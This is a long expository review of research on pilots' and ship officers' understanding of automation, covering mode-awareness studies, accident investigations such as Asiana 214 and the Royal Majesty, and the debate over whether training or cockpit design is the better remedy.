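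In a 2014 guide quoted in Air Facts' *On automation and airmanship* (2020), the Flight Safety Foundation still attributed pilots' poor understanding of automatic flight modes partly to training that emphasises "button pushing" over accurate mental models. Pilots' duties were also expanding. In *Structural Redesign of Pilot Training for Aviation Safety in Automated Aircraft*, Petitt (2018) expected pilots to take on satellite-based landing procedures and responsibility for keeping their distance from other aircraft. Petitt, an airline pilot, argued that crews must first master the existing technology so that they have enough attention left for the new work.

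Sarter and Woods did not observe a comparable group who had learned the same system another way, so they could show that pilots who trained with recipes had gaps, but not that the recipes caused them.

### What Airbus pilots learned in airline service

If airlines expect pilots to learn the rest of the system in service, it matters what they learn there. According to UC San Diego's summary, Hutchins led a team that studied this by following pilots who were moving to the Airbus A320 from the DC-8, the Fokker 100 and the Boeing 737. In about half of the cases, a researcher also rode in the cockpit.

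Researchers interviewed 15 pilots in the first days of training, 14 in their first few months of airline service, 13 after about a year, and 7 after about 18 months. In the later interviews, they asked the pilots to recall their last flight at the controls. The interviews came to 336,000 words.

Airbus distinguishes between selected modes, in which the pilot sets a target on a panel, and managed modes, in which the computer supplies targets from the programmed flight. Hutchins (2007), in *Measuring Change in Pilots' Conceptual Understandings of Autoflight*, concluded that pilots mastered the selected modes first. After 18 months, their understanding of the more complex managed modes was still changing.

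Hutchins reached this conclusion by choosing 22 terms connected with automatic flight and calculating how often pilots used each one in each round of interviews. He assumed that people talk most about what is most prominent in their minds. After a year, pilots talked more about selected modes than managed modes. After 18 months they still did, but terms for managed modes were becoming more common. He also measured which terms occurred in similar contexts, as a sign of which ideas pilots connected, and found that these connections changed over time.

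Unlike the questionnaires and the simulated flight, this study followed learning as it happened. However, it measured what pilots talked about, not whether they were right. Only seven pilots took part in the last round, so the change between 12 and 18 months could partly reflect who was still in the study. The results show that pilots keep learning in service for at least the first year and a half, but not whether that learning later stops.

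Most of the conceptual problems in the interviews concerned managed descents. *Training Managed Descent Modes*, a paper from the project, quotes a pilot who was too high after a controller changed his altitude. He raised the target speed, expecting to come down faster. The engines sped up, but the rate of descent did not increase, and he asked himself, "why is it doing that?"

The pilot probably expected the aircraft to lower its nose to gain speed, which would also have steepened the descent. Every airline pilot knows that an aircraft with idling engines gains speed this way. But when a managed descent follows its calculated path, the autopilot uses the nose to stay on the path, so only the engines can add speed. Hutchins's group found that pilots make sense of the automation using basic ideas about flying that they already have. These ideas are sound, but a pilot has to know which one applies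 in which mode.

The group then went through the airline's training materials line by line. Together, the documents covered a fairly complete set of concepts, but each one left some out. The computer-based lesson on managed descents began with an approach to Cairo of a kind that most of this American airline's pilots would never fly. It then moved to an aircraft that had flown past the point where it should have started descending, without first explaining how a normal descent works.

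The pilot handbook did include the rule that when the autopilot controls the vertical path with the aircraft's pitch, the automatic thrust system maintains the target speed. This rule would have explained the engines' behavior, but the handbook gave it in general terms and did not mention descents or the labels that a pilot would see in the cockpit. A pilot could have read it and still not thought of it when the engines sped up.

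## How often does missing knowledge cause accidents and surprises?

Most surprises do no harm. Woods and Sarter found that misunderstandings between crews and automation happened occasionally in airline service, but that the crews' skill usually prevented serious consequences. A few misunderstandings contributed to accidents. Official investigators have examined those accidents in far more detail than ordinary flights, and they often identify something the crew did not know about the machine. It is harder to tell how much the missing knowledge mattered, because the crew usually had other ways of avoiding the accident.

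### An Airbus at Moscow, 1991

In February 1991 an Airbus A310 of the East German airline Interflug was about to land at Moscow when a controller told the crew to go around because the runway was occupied. The pilots selected go-around mode, and the autopilot began to climb. The captain thought the nose was too high and pushed the control column forward. The autopilot stayed on and countered his input by moving the stabiliser to raise the nose. The pilots did not notice when the autopilot later disconnected. With its engines at takeoff thrust, the aircraft climbed almost vertically, stalled and dived. It stalled four times in about six minutes before the crew regained control. None of the 109 people aboard was injured.

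The captain believed that pushing on the column had switched off the autopilot. He and the first officer had done most of their flying on the Ilyushin Il-18, a Soviet turboprop, and the captain had only 730 hours on the A310. German investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft and concluded that the pilots did not understand how the autopilot worked in go-around mode and did not know they had to press a button to disconnect it. They also criticised the pilots for missing warnings and coordinating poorly.

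### The *Royal Majesty*, 1995

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on its way from Bermuda to Boston. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), is unusually detailed about what the officers knew.

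About an hour after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's heading and speed, without correcting for wind and current. The receiver chirped for one second and displayed the letters "DR" and "SOL", which meant it had no satellite position.

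The autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions as if they had come from satellites. The receiver marked such positions as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to check for the mark. Wind and sea pushed the ship west of its course for about 33 hours.

The officers believed that the ship was on course because the GPS and the map on the radar screen both showed it there. They also plotted its position on a chart every hour, but they took those positions from the GPS. And they trusted the autopilot to sound an alarm if its own dead reckoning differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS was also using dead reckoning, with the same heading and speed readings, the two results matched and the alarm could not sound. The NTSB thought the officers probably did not know about this limitation.

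On earlier voyages, when something interfered with the satellite signals, the radar map had jumped around and the alarm had usually sounded, so an officer could reasonably have concluded that a GPS fault would be obvious.

The officers had learned the system almost entirely on the job. The second officer, who was on watch when the ship ran aground, had trained for three weeks, which also covered fire drills, maintenance and his other duties. The company used no classroom course, simulator, checklist or examination. The autopilot's manufacturer offered training, but the company had not bought it and no international rule required it. The NTSB pointed out that people who learn a system through routine use get little practice in recognising its failures.

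The NTSB named four probable causes: the officers relied too much on the automation, the company did not train them adequately, the system's design and procedures were deficient, and the second officer did not act on several signs that the ship was off course.

It is unclear how much of this was ignorance. The NTSB cited the officers' lack of knowledge about the receiver's dead reckoning mode, but all the watch officers testified that they had seen "DR" and "SOL" before and understood them. They may have known what the letters meant without knowing that the autopilot would keep using the dead-reckoned positions. None of them noticed the letters, which were small and on a receiver in the chart room, away from the main console.

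The officers also had evidence of the ship's position that did not depend on the automation. Another navigation receiver, which used radio stations on land, gave the correct position. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar and assumed it was the one at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but never confirmed this by eye. The second officer told the master he had seen the next buoy when he had not. Lookouts reported red lights where there should have been none, and later blue and white water ahead. The depth alarm was still set to zero, its setting for use in port. At its normal setting, it might have warned the second officer up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

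A critic in Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* complained that the NTSB had concentrated on automation "to the virtual exclusion of basics". The complaint is unfair to the investigators' analysis, which covers these lapses one by one, but reasonable for their statement of probable cause, which covers them in a single clause.

### Asiana Flight 214, 2013

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 was too high on its approach to San Francisco. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected flight level change, a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel. That altitude was above the aircraft, so the automatic system began a climb. He switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle then changed to hold mode, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot put them and does not control speed.

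Over the next 70 seconds the aircraft slowed from 169 to 109 knots, although the crew had selected 137. It hit a seawall in front of the runway, and three of the 291 passengers died.

In *Automation exceptions and flight path management*, Cox, who investigated the crew's operations for the NTSB, reported that all three pilots in the cockpit had expected the autothrottle to engage by itself and hold the selected speed. The 777's autothrottle normally does this. A feature pilots call "wake-up" engages it if the aircraft becomes too slow, but not in hold mode.

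According to Cox, Boeing's manual was unclear about this exception and the airline's training slides left it out. The simulator lesson demonstrated the wake-up feature without showing when it would fail. But one instructor had run into the exception several times and warned his students about it, including the pilot flying. UPI (2013) reported that two pilots from the same class, held about three months before the accident, remembered the warning.

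The pilot flying nevertheless told investigators he had believed the autothrottle was "always working", even in hold. He may have forgotten the warning or never taken it in. He also said he had not been very confident about his knowledge of the system and felt he should study more, so he knew he had gaps but did not know this was one of them.

Cox wrote that many of the 777 pilots investigators spoke with did not know about the exception either, and FlightGlobal reported similar misunderstandings among pilots of the Boeing 787. In an article published by Informa Markets, someone who took part in the investigation recalls asking the head of 777 training at a large US airline how well pilots had understood the exception before the accident, and being told that it was not well understood at all. The article also claims that Asiana's instructor did not understand it, which is hard to reconcile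 with Cox's account and the classmates' memories. Perhaps he knew from experience that the autothrottle might not engage but could not explain why.

In *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), the NTSB concluded that the pilot's "faulty mental model" of the automation led him to unintentionally switch off automatic speed control. It listed this among the probable causes, along with the crew's poor management of the descent, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and delay in abandoning the landing. The contributing factors included fatigue and the complexity of the automatic systems, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately.

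The crew also came close to restoring speed control by accident. If both pilots' flight directors had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have changed to a mode that held 137 knots. The instructor followed an informal airline practice of switching both off and then turning his own back on, but the two switches were never off together.

Boeing disputed the NTSB's view of the system. According to Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214*, the company pointed to more than 55 million safe landings with it across several aircraft models. That record suggests that pilots seldom crash because of the exception, though many of them could still be unaware of it.

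The crew could have saved the aircraft without knowing the rule. The weather was clear, and lights beside the runway showed that the aircraft was too low. Cox calculated that a pilot pushed the levers forward 28 seconds after the speed dropped below 137 knots. He thought the crew was slow to step in partly because Asiana encouraged its pilots to use as much automation as possible. The NTSB also judged that if the pilot had flown the 777 by hand more often in training, he would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power.

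### Lion Air Flight 610, 2018

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX 8 of the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard. The aircraft had a new function called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down to prevent a stall. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which was miscalibrated, so MCAS pushed the nose down when it should not have.

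The Lion Air pilots had no belief, right or wrong, about how MCAS worked, because nobody had told them it existed. The Phnom Penh Post quoted the Indonesian investigators' finding that the flight manual and crew training "did not include information about MCAS". A pilot who had memorised the whole manual would still not have known why the nose kept going down. The Asiana pilot, by contrast, had heard the rule he needed in class.

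The missing information was only one of the causes the investigators identified. Euronews (2019) summarised their findings as a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, and Molloy (2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*) counted nine contributing factors in the final report.

The crew also lacked knowledge they were supposed to have. According to AVweb's *Faulty Design, Weak Pilot Training and Maintenance Lapses Caused 737 MAX Crash*, the first officer took four minutes to find the right checklist because he was not familiar with the steps that pilots must memorize. He had 4,286 hours on the 737, and his instructors had noted weaknesses in his knowledge of standard procedures.

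The same aircraft had control problems on its previous flight, but that crew landed it. They had the same manual, so a crew could apparently survive the malfunction without knowing about MCAS, though the two flights may have differed in other ways.

### What the FAA's experts found

Individual cases show how missing knowledge can contribute to an accident, but not how often it does. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has taken part in two broad reviews of the evidence. The foreword to its 1996 report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*, begins with an accident that resembled the Moscow incident. In 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people, after the crew and the autopilot worked against each other.

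The human factors team concluded that pilots "too frequently had limited understanding" of what automation could do and how it behaved, according to a passage from its report quoted by the aviation journalist David Learmount. Pilots also disagreed widely about which modes suited each phase of flight and whether to keep the automation on in unusual situations.

The team found these weaknesses across the fleet, regardless of manufacturer or airline, including in aircraft types that had not had accidents. It did not blame pilots alone, and thought that designers, airlines, regulators and researchers also knew too little about human performance.

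Seventeen years later, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, made up of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers, updated this work. Its *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) draws on several kinds of evidence, each with its own weaknesses.

| Source | Number examined | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official reports on accidents and major incidents | 26 accidents, 20 major incidents | Investigators follow up many lines of inquiry | They often cannot establish what the crew intended |
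| Incident reports by pilots and air traffic staff, 2001–2007 | 734 | The writers know what they intended | Written from memory, and frequent reports do not prove a frequent problem |
| Trained observers on ordinary flights | 9,155 flights | Include flights on which nothing went wrong | The group received combined results and a sample of the observers' notes |

Investigators had identified some lack of knowledge associated with over 40 percent of the accidents (at least 11) and 30 percent of the major incidents (about six).

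The 40 percent figure covers gaps in any kind of knowledge. Investigators listed incomplete understanding of automatic modes and how they interact, but also gaps in knowledge of working as a crew, recovering from unusual attitudes, and the aircraft's aerodynamic limits. The share of accidents that involved knowledge of automation can therefore be no larger than 40 percent and is probably smaller. The working group also chose only accidents relevant to managing the flight path, so the figure does not apply to airline accidents in general.

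The figure for shipping is similar. The NTSB's report on the *Royal Majesty* cites a study of 100 marine accidents, which found that inadequate knowledge of equipment contributed to 35 of them. The most common problem was misusing radar or not using it, so this figure also covers much more than automation.

The percentages may also depend on which agency investigated. The working group found that accident investigation agencies differ considerably in the topics they cover. If an agency does not ask what the crew knew about the autopilot, it will not report a gap, even though asking routinely may reveal one in almost every crew.

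The FAA reviews are not fully independent of the research described earlier. Woods and Sarter wrote that they took part in the 1996 team's work, and both were members of the 2013 group. But the 2013 group also included Boeing and Airbus staff, who had less reason to emphasise pilots' difficulties with their companies' designs. The group agreed that highly integrated cockpits had increased what pilots need to know, and that pilots were still making errors by confusing one mode with another.

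### A gap found after an accident

Investigators look for gaps in a crew's knowledge after they know how the flight ended, and this can distort their judgement. Woods and Cook's *Perspectives on Human Error* describes one such effect, hindsight bias. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff began publishing in 1975, people read about an event and estimated how likely various outcomes had been. Those who knew the real outcome rated it as more likely than those who did not, even when told to ignore what they knew. People also overestimated what others could have known beforehand.

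The other effect is outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. In a 1991 study by Caplan, Posner and Cheney, anaesthetists rated the quality of care in a set of cases. They rated the same care as worse when the patient came to serious harm than when the outcome was milder.

Hindsight bias can make a gap in knowledge look like carelessness. A reviewer who knows that the Asiana autothrottle was in hold mode may find it hard to imagine a crew seeing nothing unusual in the word "hold". Unlike the crew, the reviewer also knows which of the aircraft's many rules was about to matter.

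Investigators can also give a real gap in knowledge too much weight. Suppose a 737-300 runs off the runway after its brakes fail in an aborted takeoff. If investigators asked the pilot how the autothrottle behaves at 40 knots, they would probably find a gap, since most of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulated flight had the same one. But that gap would not have caused the accident.

To find out whether missing knowledge makes accidents more likely, researchers need to know how common the same gap is among crews who land safely. If 40 percent of crews in accidents and 40 percent of other crews lack the same piece of knowledge, there is no sign that lacking it increases the risk. The working group could not make this comparison from its accident reports because nobody questions crews in the same depth after an uneventful flight.

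Observers on ordinary flights come closest to answering this question. Among flights where they rated the crew's use of automation as poor or marginal, the aircraft was much more likely to depart from its intended path if they had also noted a lack of knowledge. This is better evidence than a count of accidents because it includes flights that ended safely. But the observers judged what crews knew from what they did, without testing them. They may also have been more likely to note a lack of knowledge after watching a flight go wrong.

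The same observers praised crews who anticipated what the automation would do when its mode changed. They seldom marked down crews who did not, apparently because failing to anticipate it was normal. If most crews fail to anticipate mode changes, investigators will find the same failure in most crews who crash.

Even a very common gap in knowledge can contribute to an accident. Woods and Cook argue that accidents in complex systems happen only when several small failures combine, each necessary but none sufficient alone. Many 777 pilots did not know about the hold mode exception, and nearly all of them landed safely because they didn't also arrive too high, slow down with the levers at idle and fail to check their speed. The Asiana pilot's misunderstanding may still have been necessary to his accident. Because each accident has several necessary failures, the shares of accidents "caused"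 by each kind of failure would add up to well over 100 percent.

Woods and Sarter call many such events "going sour" accidents. These start with a minor problem that the crew could recover from, and the people and the machine together gradually turn it into an emergency. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* had some 33 hours in which any of several ordinary checks could have revealed the problem. After such an accident, it is easy to pick out one moment when the crew should have realised what was happening. Woods and Sarter warn that fixing only what went wrong at that moment, for example by sending pilots a bulletin about one mode, leaves the larger problem that the system as a whole is hard to understand.

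### Surprises without missing knowledge

Some surprises do not involve missing knowledge. Mauro and colleagues list three possible sources of surprise: an unnoticed failure of a sensor or other equipment, a display that gives too little information, and a faulty mental model. Only the last is clearly a matter of what the operator knows.

Woods and Cook's idea of local rationality helps to explain why. People generally act sensibly given the information they have picked up, what they know, how much of it comes to mind, and the goals they are balancing. An operator can know a system thoroughly and still act on the wrong information. The pilots who missed the mode change in Johnson and Pritchett's experiment probably knew what the new mode did but did not know they were in it.

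Instructors described a similar case to the 2013 working group. In a simulator exercise with a failed engine, the procedure requires the crew to switch the collision warning system to a mode that points out nearby aircraft but gives no instructions to avoid them. If the system was still in that mode in a later exercise, crews commonly did nothing about an approaching aircraft, even when they could see it clearly. The instructors thought the crews had become used to waiting for instructions. These pilots knew how to avoid another aircraft, so the habit of looking out of the window might have helped them more than further knowledge of the system.

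A simple test for missing knowledge is to ask whether noticing the display would have been enough. It probably would have been on the *Royal Majesty*, whose officers said they understood "DR" and "SOL". Seeing the word "hold" might not have been enough for the Asiana pilot, who thought the autothrottle kept working in that mode.

The test is not clear-cut, because knowledge affects what people notice. Pulling back the levers can put the autothrottle in hold, but a pilot who thinks the autothrottle is always working has no reason to check the mode display afterwards. Woods and Sarter therefore hold that surprises are most likely when users have gaps in their mental models, the automation acts without an immediate instruction, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what share of surprises comes from missing knowledge alone.

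Mauro and colleagues' results do not provide that share either. Many of their pilots could not explain the harder events, but the researchers did not ask whether these pilots had been surprised in flight, or whether those who could explain the events well were surprised less often.

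## Is the remedy better training or better design?

When pilots misunderstand a mode, their airline can teach them how it works, or the manufacturer can change the mode or its cockpit display. Woods and colleagues recommended both. They wanted fewer and simpler modes, displays that make mode changes stand out, and training that prepares pilots for infrequent situations. They also noticed why training tends to be favored over redesign. If operators learn an extra mode on the job and take the blame for confusing it with another, designers can overlook the difficulty it adds.

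### Teaching knowledge where pilots will need it

People who can recite a fact may still fail to think of it when they need it, so Woods and colleagues argued that training should tie each fact to the situations that call for it. A lesson on the 737-300's autothrottle could go beyond listing its modes and have pilots stop a simulated takeoff at 40 knots, then find the thrust levers moving forward again. Woods and colleagues also argued that training has to continue after the first course, because routine flights give pilots little practice with difficult cases.

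In *Autopilot Tutor*, Sherry, Feary and colleagues describe a program that teaches in this way. It runs in a web browser and shows a working mode control panel and flight display. The program gives the pilot an instruction from a controller and immediately corrects any mistake in carrying it out. In one exercise, the aircraft is level at 5,000 feet and the controller clears it to climb to 6,000. The pilot has to know that this autopilot starts to climb only after the pilot dials in 6,000 and then pulls the altitude knob. The pilot then predicts which labels the mode display will show.

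The program also shows information that the real cockpit does not. A label beside each control states what it would do in the aircraft's current situation. This matters for the vertical speed wheel, which normally sets how fast the aircraft climbs to the selected altitude. If the pilot turns the wheel while the autopilot is capturing that altitude, the autopilot cancels the capture and the aircraft flies past the altitude. Another marking shows where capture will begin at the present rate of climb. The program gradually removes these aids as the pilot improves, because the cockpit does not have them. The labels would be useful there too, which is a reason to improve the cockpit display.

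Sherry and colleagues built the exercises from the autopilot's software, so the rules should be right even in rare cases, unlike those in the airline manual that Javaux checked. They planned to compare airline pilots who used the tutor with pilots who studied the ordinary manuals, on whether they could choose the right action and predict what the autopilot would do. They published their description of the tutor before running that experiment, so it shows how such training could work but not how effective it is.

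### Does it help to know how a machine works?

Airlines have little training time, and explaining how a system works takes some of it. Almost everyone can use a telephone without knowing how the network connects the call. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, suggested that an explanation helps only when it lets people work out the operating steps.

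They tested this with 40 people and a small panel of switches, buttons and lights. The task was to make one of the lights flash. Half the participants learned ten procedures by rote. The other half received the same training, but first learned that the panel controlled a "phaser bank", an energy weapon on the starship in *Star Trek*. They learned that power flowed through a booster into two accumulators, and that a selector switch connected one of them to the weapon. Two of the procedures were for normal operation and eight were for faults. The researchers made some of them longer than necessary to see who would find a short cut.

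| Result | Learned how the device worked | Learned by rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn one procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct responses over three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct responses one week later | 79% | 71% |
| Short cuts, out of a possible 25% of responses | 10% | 2% |

Most of the time saved came from the first procedure people learned and the two that introduced switching to the other accumulator when one had failed. The rote group took two to three times as long on the switching procedures because they had no explanation for the extra steps.

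The explanation took more time than it saved. Participants who received it spent an average of 1,141 seconds learning how the device worked, then learned the ten procedures about 760 seconds faster than the rote group. If they had kept saving 76 seconds per procedure, they would have recovered the time after 15 procedures. A flight management system involves far more tasks than that, which favours explaining how it works, provided the saving carries over from a toy panel to a cockpit.

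Rote learning was nearly good enough for ordinary operation. A week later, the rote group carried out the two normal procedures correctly 95 and 87 percent of the time, against 99 and 97 percent for the group given the explanation. With the eight faults, the rote group averaged only about 51 percent and the other group about 59 percent. The explanation helped somewhat with the faults but did not make people reliable at handling them.

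Most people in both groups responded wrongly to one fault. An indicator light showed that the accumulator was working, so if the weapon did not fire, the weapon was broken. Yet 80 percent of the people who had studied the diagram and 90 percent of the rote group tried the second accumulator. They seem to have merged several procedures into one rule, "if one accumulator fails, try the other", much as Javaux thought pilots merge similar mode rules. People who knew the mechanism were also more likely to conclude wrongly that the device could not work and give up without pressing the firing button.

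In a second experiment, Kieras and Bovair asked people to work out the procedures themselves while thinking aloud. Those who knew the mechanism worked out the steps almost directly. The others reached similarly correct procedures, but with much more effort and by trial and error, which is not an option on a passenger flight.

The content of the explanation also matters. Kieras reports in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* that people benefited from information that let them infer the exact steps, while the device's overall function and the principles behind it were unimportant. This finding fits Mauro and colleagues' four questions about each mode, which leave out the engineering. However, the laboratory device was much simpler than an autopilot and never changed modes by itself.

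### Letting pilots work out the fault

Researchers at Delft University of Technology asked whether pilots learn more when they have to find the explanation themselves. They divided 45 Dutch private pilots, who were qualified to fly on instruments but not on any type of airliner, into three groups of 15. Everyone had the same 15-minute lesson on how an autopilot works, followed by two hours of training in a simulator that moved like a light twin-engined aircraft.

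The training covered one autopilot function at a time. After learning a function, the pilots met a failure that affected it, such as a blocked airspeed sensor, which feeds false data to the mode that climbs at a chosen speed. They flew each failure twice, and the groups differed only in how they approached the first attempt:

- one group heard in advance what would fail and how to respond;
- another had to work out the problem without help;
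- the third had to work it out with two scripted hints, which narrowed down first the possible causes and then the possible solutions.

Before the second attempt, everyone heard the answer. The pilots then took a written test and flew six test flights, each with a failure. Four of the failures were new and two had appeared in the training. After each flight, the researchers asked the pilots what had gone wrong.

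| Result | Explored with hints | Explored without hints | Heard the answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures diagnosed correctly (average) | 74% | 51% | 49% |
| Flights solved in the time allowed (median, out of 6) | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Written test (median, out of 10) | 7 | 6 | 7 |

The gain in diagnosis is large, and the group with hints differed clearly from both other groups in statistical tests. Exploring without hints was no better than hearing the answer first. The percentages fit scores out of seven better than scores out of six, so the researchers may have counted one flight twice, but that would not explain a gap this large.

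The other results are weaker. Both exploring groups took a little over two minutes on average to find the most automated mode that still worked, compared with about two and a half minutes for the pilots who had heard the answers first. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the group that explored without hints was significantly faster. The groups did not differ significantly in how many flights they solved, how often they changed modes or how much effort they reported during the test. The researchers had expected exploration to help most with new failures, but it did not.

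The pilots with hints scored no higher than the others on the written test about the autopilot, but they were much better at recognising what had happened to it. This would be expected if the training had made their knowledge less inert, as Woods and colleagues recommended. However, no group received hints without exploring, so the benefit may have come as much from the hints as from the exploring.

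The pilots were tested on the same day they were trained, so the test did not show what they would remember after six months of routine flying. The training lasted only two hours, and some pilots struggled to choose a suitable mode even before anything had failed. All the test problems were equipment failures, whereas in the surprises that Sarter and Woods studied, the automation was mostly working as designed. A pilot who is good at finding a broken sensor may still not know why a working autopilot did not follow an instruction.

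Airline pilots train under assessment, and fear of looking incompetent might discourage them from exploring. Sepulcri (2024), in *Determining the Effects of Performance Pressure on Learning During Recurrent Pilot Training*, tested this with 17 pilots with airline licences who were learning an unfamiliar autopilot. Prompts designed to put pressure on nine of them made those pilots more anxious but had no significant effect on how they used the autopilot or performed in the test. With groups of eight and nine, though, the experiment could have detected only a large effect, and Sepulcri recommended repeating it with more guidance and more tightly controlled scenarios.

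### Norman's case against poor feedback

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) that people were blaming automation for a fault in its design. He wrote that automated systems work well in normal conditions but do not keep their operators informed, so the operators are unprepared when conditions exceed what the system can handle.

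In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit. The aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew regained control. They had no time to work out the cause.

Norman asked his readers to imagine that the captain had given control to the first officer instead, who would probably have mentioned the growing correction, as a human pilot would with ice on a wing. Either way, the captain has handed over the flying, but only the first officer would comment on it along the way.

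He described the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft on Cape Cod to show that automation was not essential to the problem. The first officer called out that the approach was too low, and the captain did not reply. The captain seldom replied to such calls, so the first officer did not realise that the captain was incapacitated and possibly dead. In a simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to become incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

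In a third case, the crew of a three-engined airliner did not notice that fuel was pouring from one wing until the second officer mentioned an odd reading on a gauge. The captain then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right, because the autopilot had been holding the heavier wing up. Norman acknowledged that in all three cases the information was available and nobody attended to it. An airline could train its pilots to watch the wheel, but people are bad at watching something that hardly changes for hours. Here the better remedy seems to be a cockpit that draws attention to the autopilot's corrections.

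Norman wanted the cockpit to give continual, natural feedback like that between colleagues, but admitted that "we do not yet know how to do it". More alarms would not help, because crews already had too many. He proposed that designers make automation either more intelligent, so that it can comment on what it is doing, or less intelligent, so that people stay involved.

The argument for better design also applies to what operators learn. Norman held that people build their mental model of a machine entirely from its displays, surroundings and instructions. If the displays are misleading, even a capable and diligent person will learn the wrong model. Woods and colleagues drew on his work when they wrote that a flawed mental model is more likely to indicate a poorly designed device than "some inadequacy of the user's mental machinery".

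They compare the device with the user's mind and leave out training. The five physicians who misunderstood the heated humidifier that Cook and colleagues studied were probably not all unusually slow to learn. The device's hidden modes point to the design, but a better introduction from the manufacturer might also have filled the gap in their knowledge. When nearly every user has the same gap, we can rule out individual failings, but the cause could still be a course or manual they shared.

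### What better displays could take over

Designers can sometimes remove the need for knowledge. *Designing User-Interfaces for the Cockpit* (Sherry, Polson and Feary, 2001) divides the use of a flight management system into five steps and describes a common design error for each.

| What the pilot has to do | Design error |
|---|---|
| Turn the controller's instruction into a task the computer can do | The computer has no function for that task |
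| Find the right page or control | Nothing on the display leads to it |
| Type the data in the right format | The page does not show the format |
| Put the entry in the right place | No label shows where it goes |
| Check that the aircraft is doing what was intended | The display leaves the pilot to calculate or remember what it means |

For example, a Boeing 777 pilot types "R20" to fly parallel to the programmed route, 20 miles to its right. The page does not show this format, and no other task uses it. Pilots on airline flights had forgotten it and tried one entry after another until the computer accepted one. For other instructions, the computer has no matching function. If a controller asks a crew to cross a waypoint at a certain altitude and speed, the pilot has to calculate the necessary rate of descent, then find a combination of speed, thrust and airbrakes that achieves it.

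Sherry and colleagues reported that 74 percent of 102 tasks on the 777's system required pilots to remember a sequence of actions, as did 46 percent of the tasks that come up less than once in 20 flights. Citing research on how people use computers, they estimated that a step without visual cues takes two to ten times as long to teach, and that people who rarely perform it have less than an even chance of completing it. The 74 percent comes from their analysis of the displays and does not measure pilot error.

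Knowing to type "R20" has nothing to do with flying, and a menu would make it unnecessary, so it is the clearest kind of case for redesign. But by the later sessions in Sarter and Woods's study of training, pilots had mostly overcome difficulties over which keys to press. Their lasting trouble was with how modes behave, which a menu would not fix. Better prompts might help indirectly, by freeing course hours for teaching mode behaviour. Sherry and colleagues also warned that graphical screens help only if they match the tasks pilots are trying to do.

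For mode behaviour, Woods and colleagues also suggested displays that highlight each mode change as it happens, show what the aircraft will do as a result, and keep a visible history of instructions and responses. Some of this information could reach pilots through sound or touch, like the vibration of the control column that warns of a stall. They saw objections to most of these ideas. Sounds can distract busy pilots, and the experiments on touch had used systems with only a few modes. If both pilots had to approve every mode change, they would remember the changes better but lose much of the relief that automation gives them.

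### Does automation have to be complicated?

Mauro and colleagues accepted that better interfaces might simplify some tasks, but argued that nobody can substantially reduce the complexity of the automation itself. It has to fly an aircraft through a complex and changing environment with very little help from the pilots, so its rules must be complex too, and pilots need to understand them more deeply.

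This is convincing for some rules, since any system that calculates a descent must take the aircraft's altitude, speed and distance from the waypoint into account. It is much less convincing for others, such as those for altitude capture, where Rushby's alternative design would have done what pilots expected in the same airspace and weather. The takeoff event in Mauro and colleagues' questionnaire falls in between, because there may be good reasons for not letting the autopilot turn close to the ground, but they do not explain why most cockpits do not show the height limit.

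Mauro and colleagues' own results support better displays as well as better teaching. The two events that pilots explained worst were also the ones whose causes are least visible in the cockpit. An instructor can explain that changing the runway may leave a gap in the route, but pilots also need to know when their current route has one, which a display can show.

Neither side has direct evidence that its remedy works better. The Delft experiment compared ways of training on one cockpit design, and Norman compared cockpits in a thought experiment. To choose between the remedies, researchers would have to give some pilots better training and others a better display, then test both groups months later in situations neither had practised.

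### Using fewer functions

Airlines' third option is to stop pilots from using the functions they find hardest. Sherry and colleagues reported that many airlines had put notices on such functions telling pilots not to use them, or taught only a limited use of them. This costs little, and the rote learners' results on the normal procedures suggest that it works most of the time.

Mauro and colleagues described a drawback of airlines teaching only the mechanics of certain procedures and allowing pilots no others: the pilots understand less of the system. When something happens outside those procedures, they are more likely to be surprised and less able to explain what they see. Banning pilots from using a mode also does not stop the aircraft from entering it by itself.

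Woods and colleagues also recommended fewer modes, but they meant that designers should remove them from the machine. A banned mode can still surprise people if it remains in the machine. The drawback of removing a mode is that somebody usually wanted it. Woods and colleagues noted that managers, marketing staff and even operators press for flexible systems with many options, although few people use more than a small part of the options they get.

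Designers can also restrict what pilots do with a mode by building a system that rejects unsuitable inputs. Woods and colleagues pointed out that this works only if there is one correct action for each intention, or if the system can infer what the pilot intends. Otherwise it would query almost every input and become a nuisance.

### What the FAA now asks of airlines

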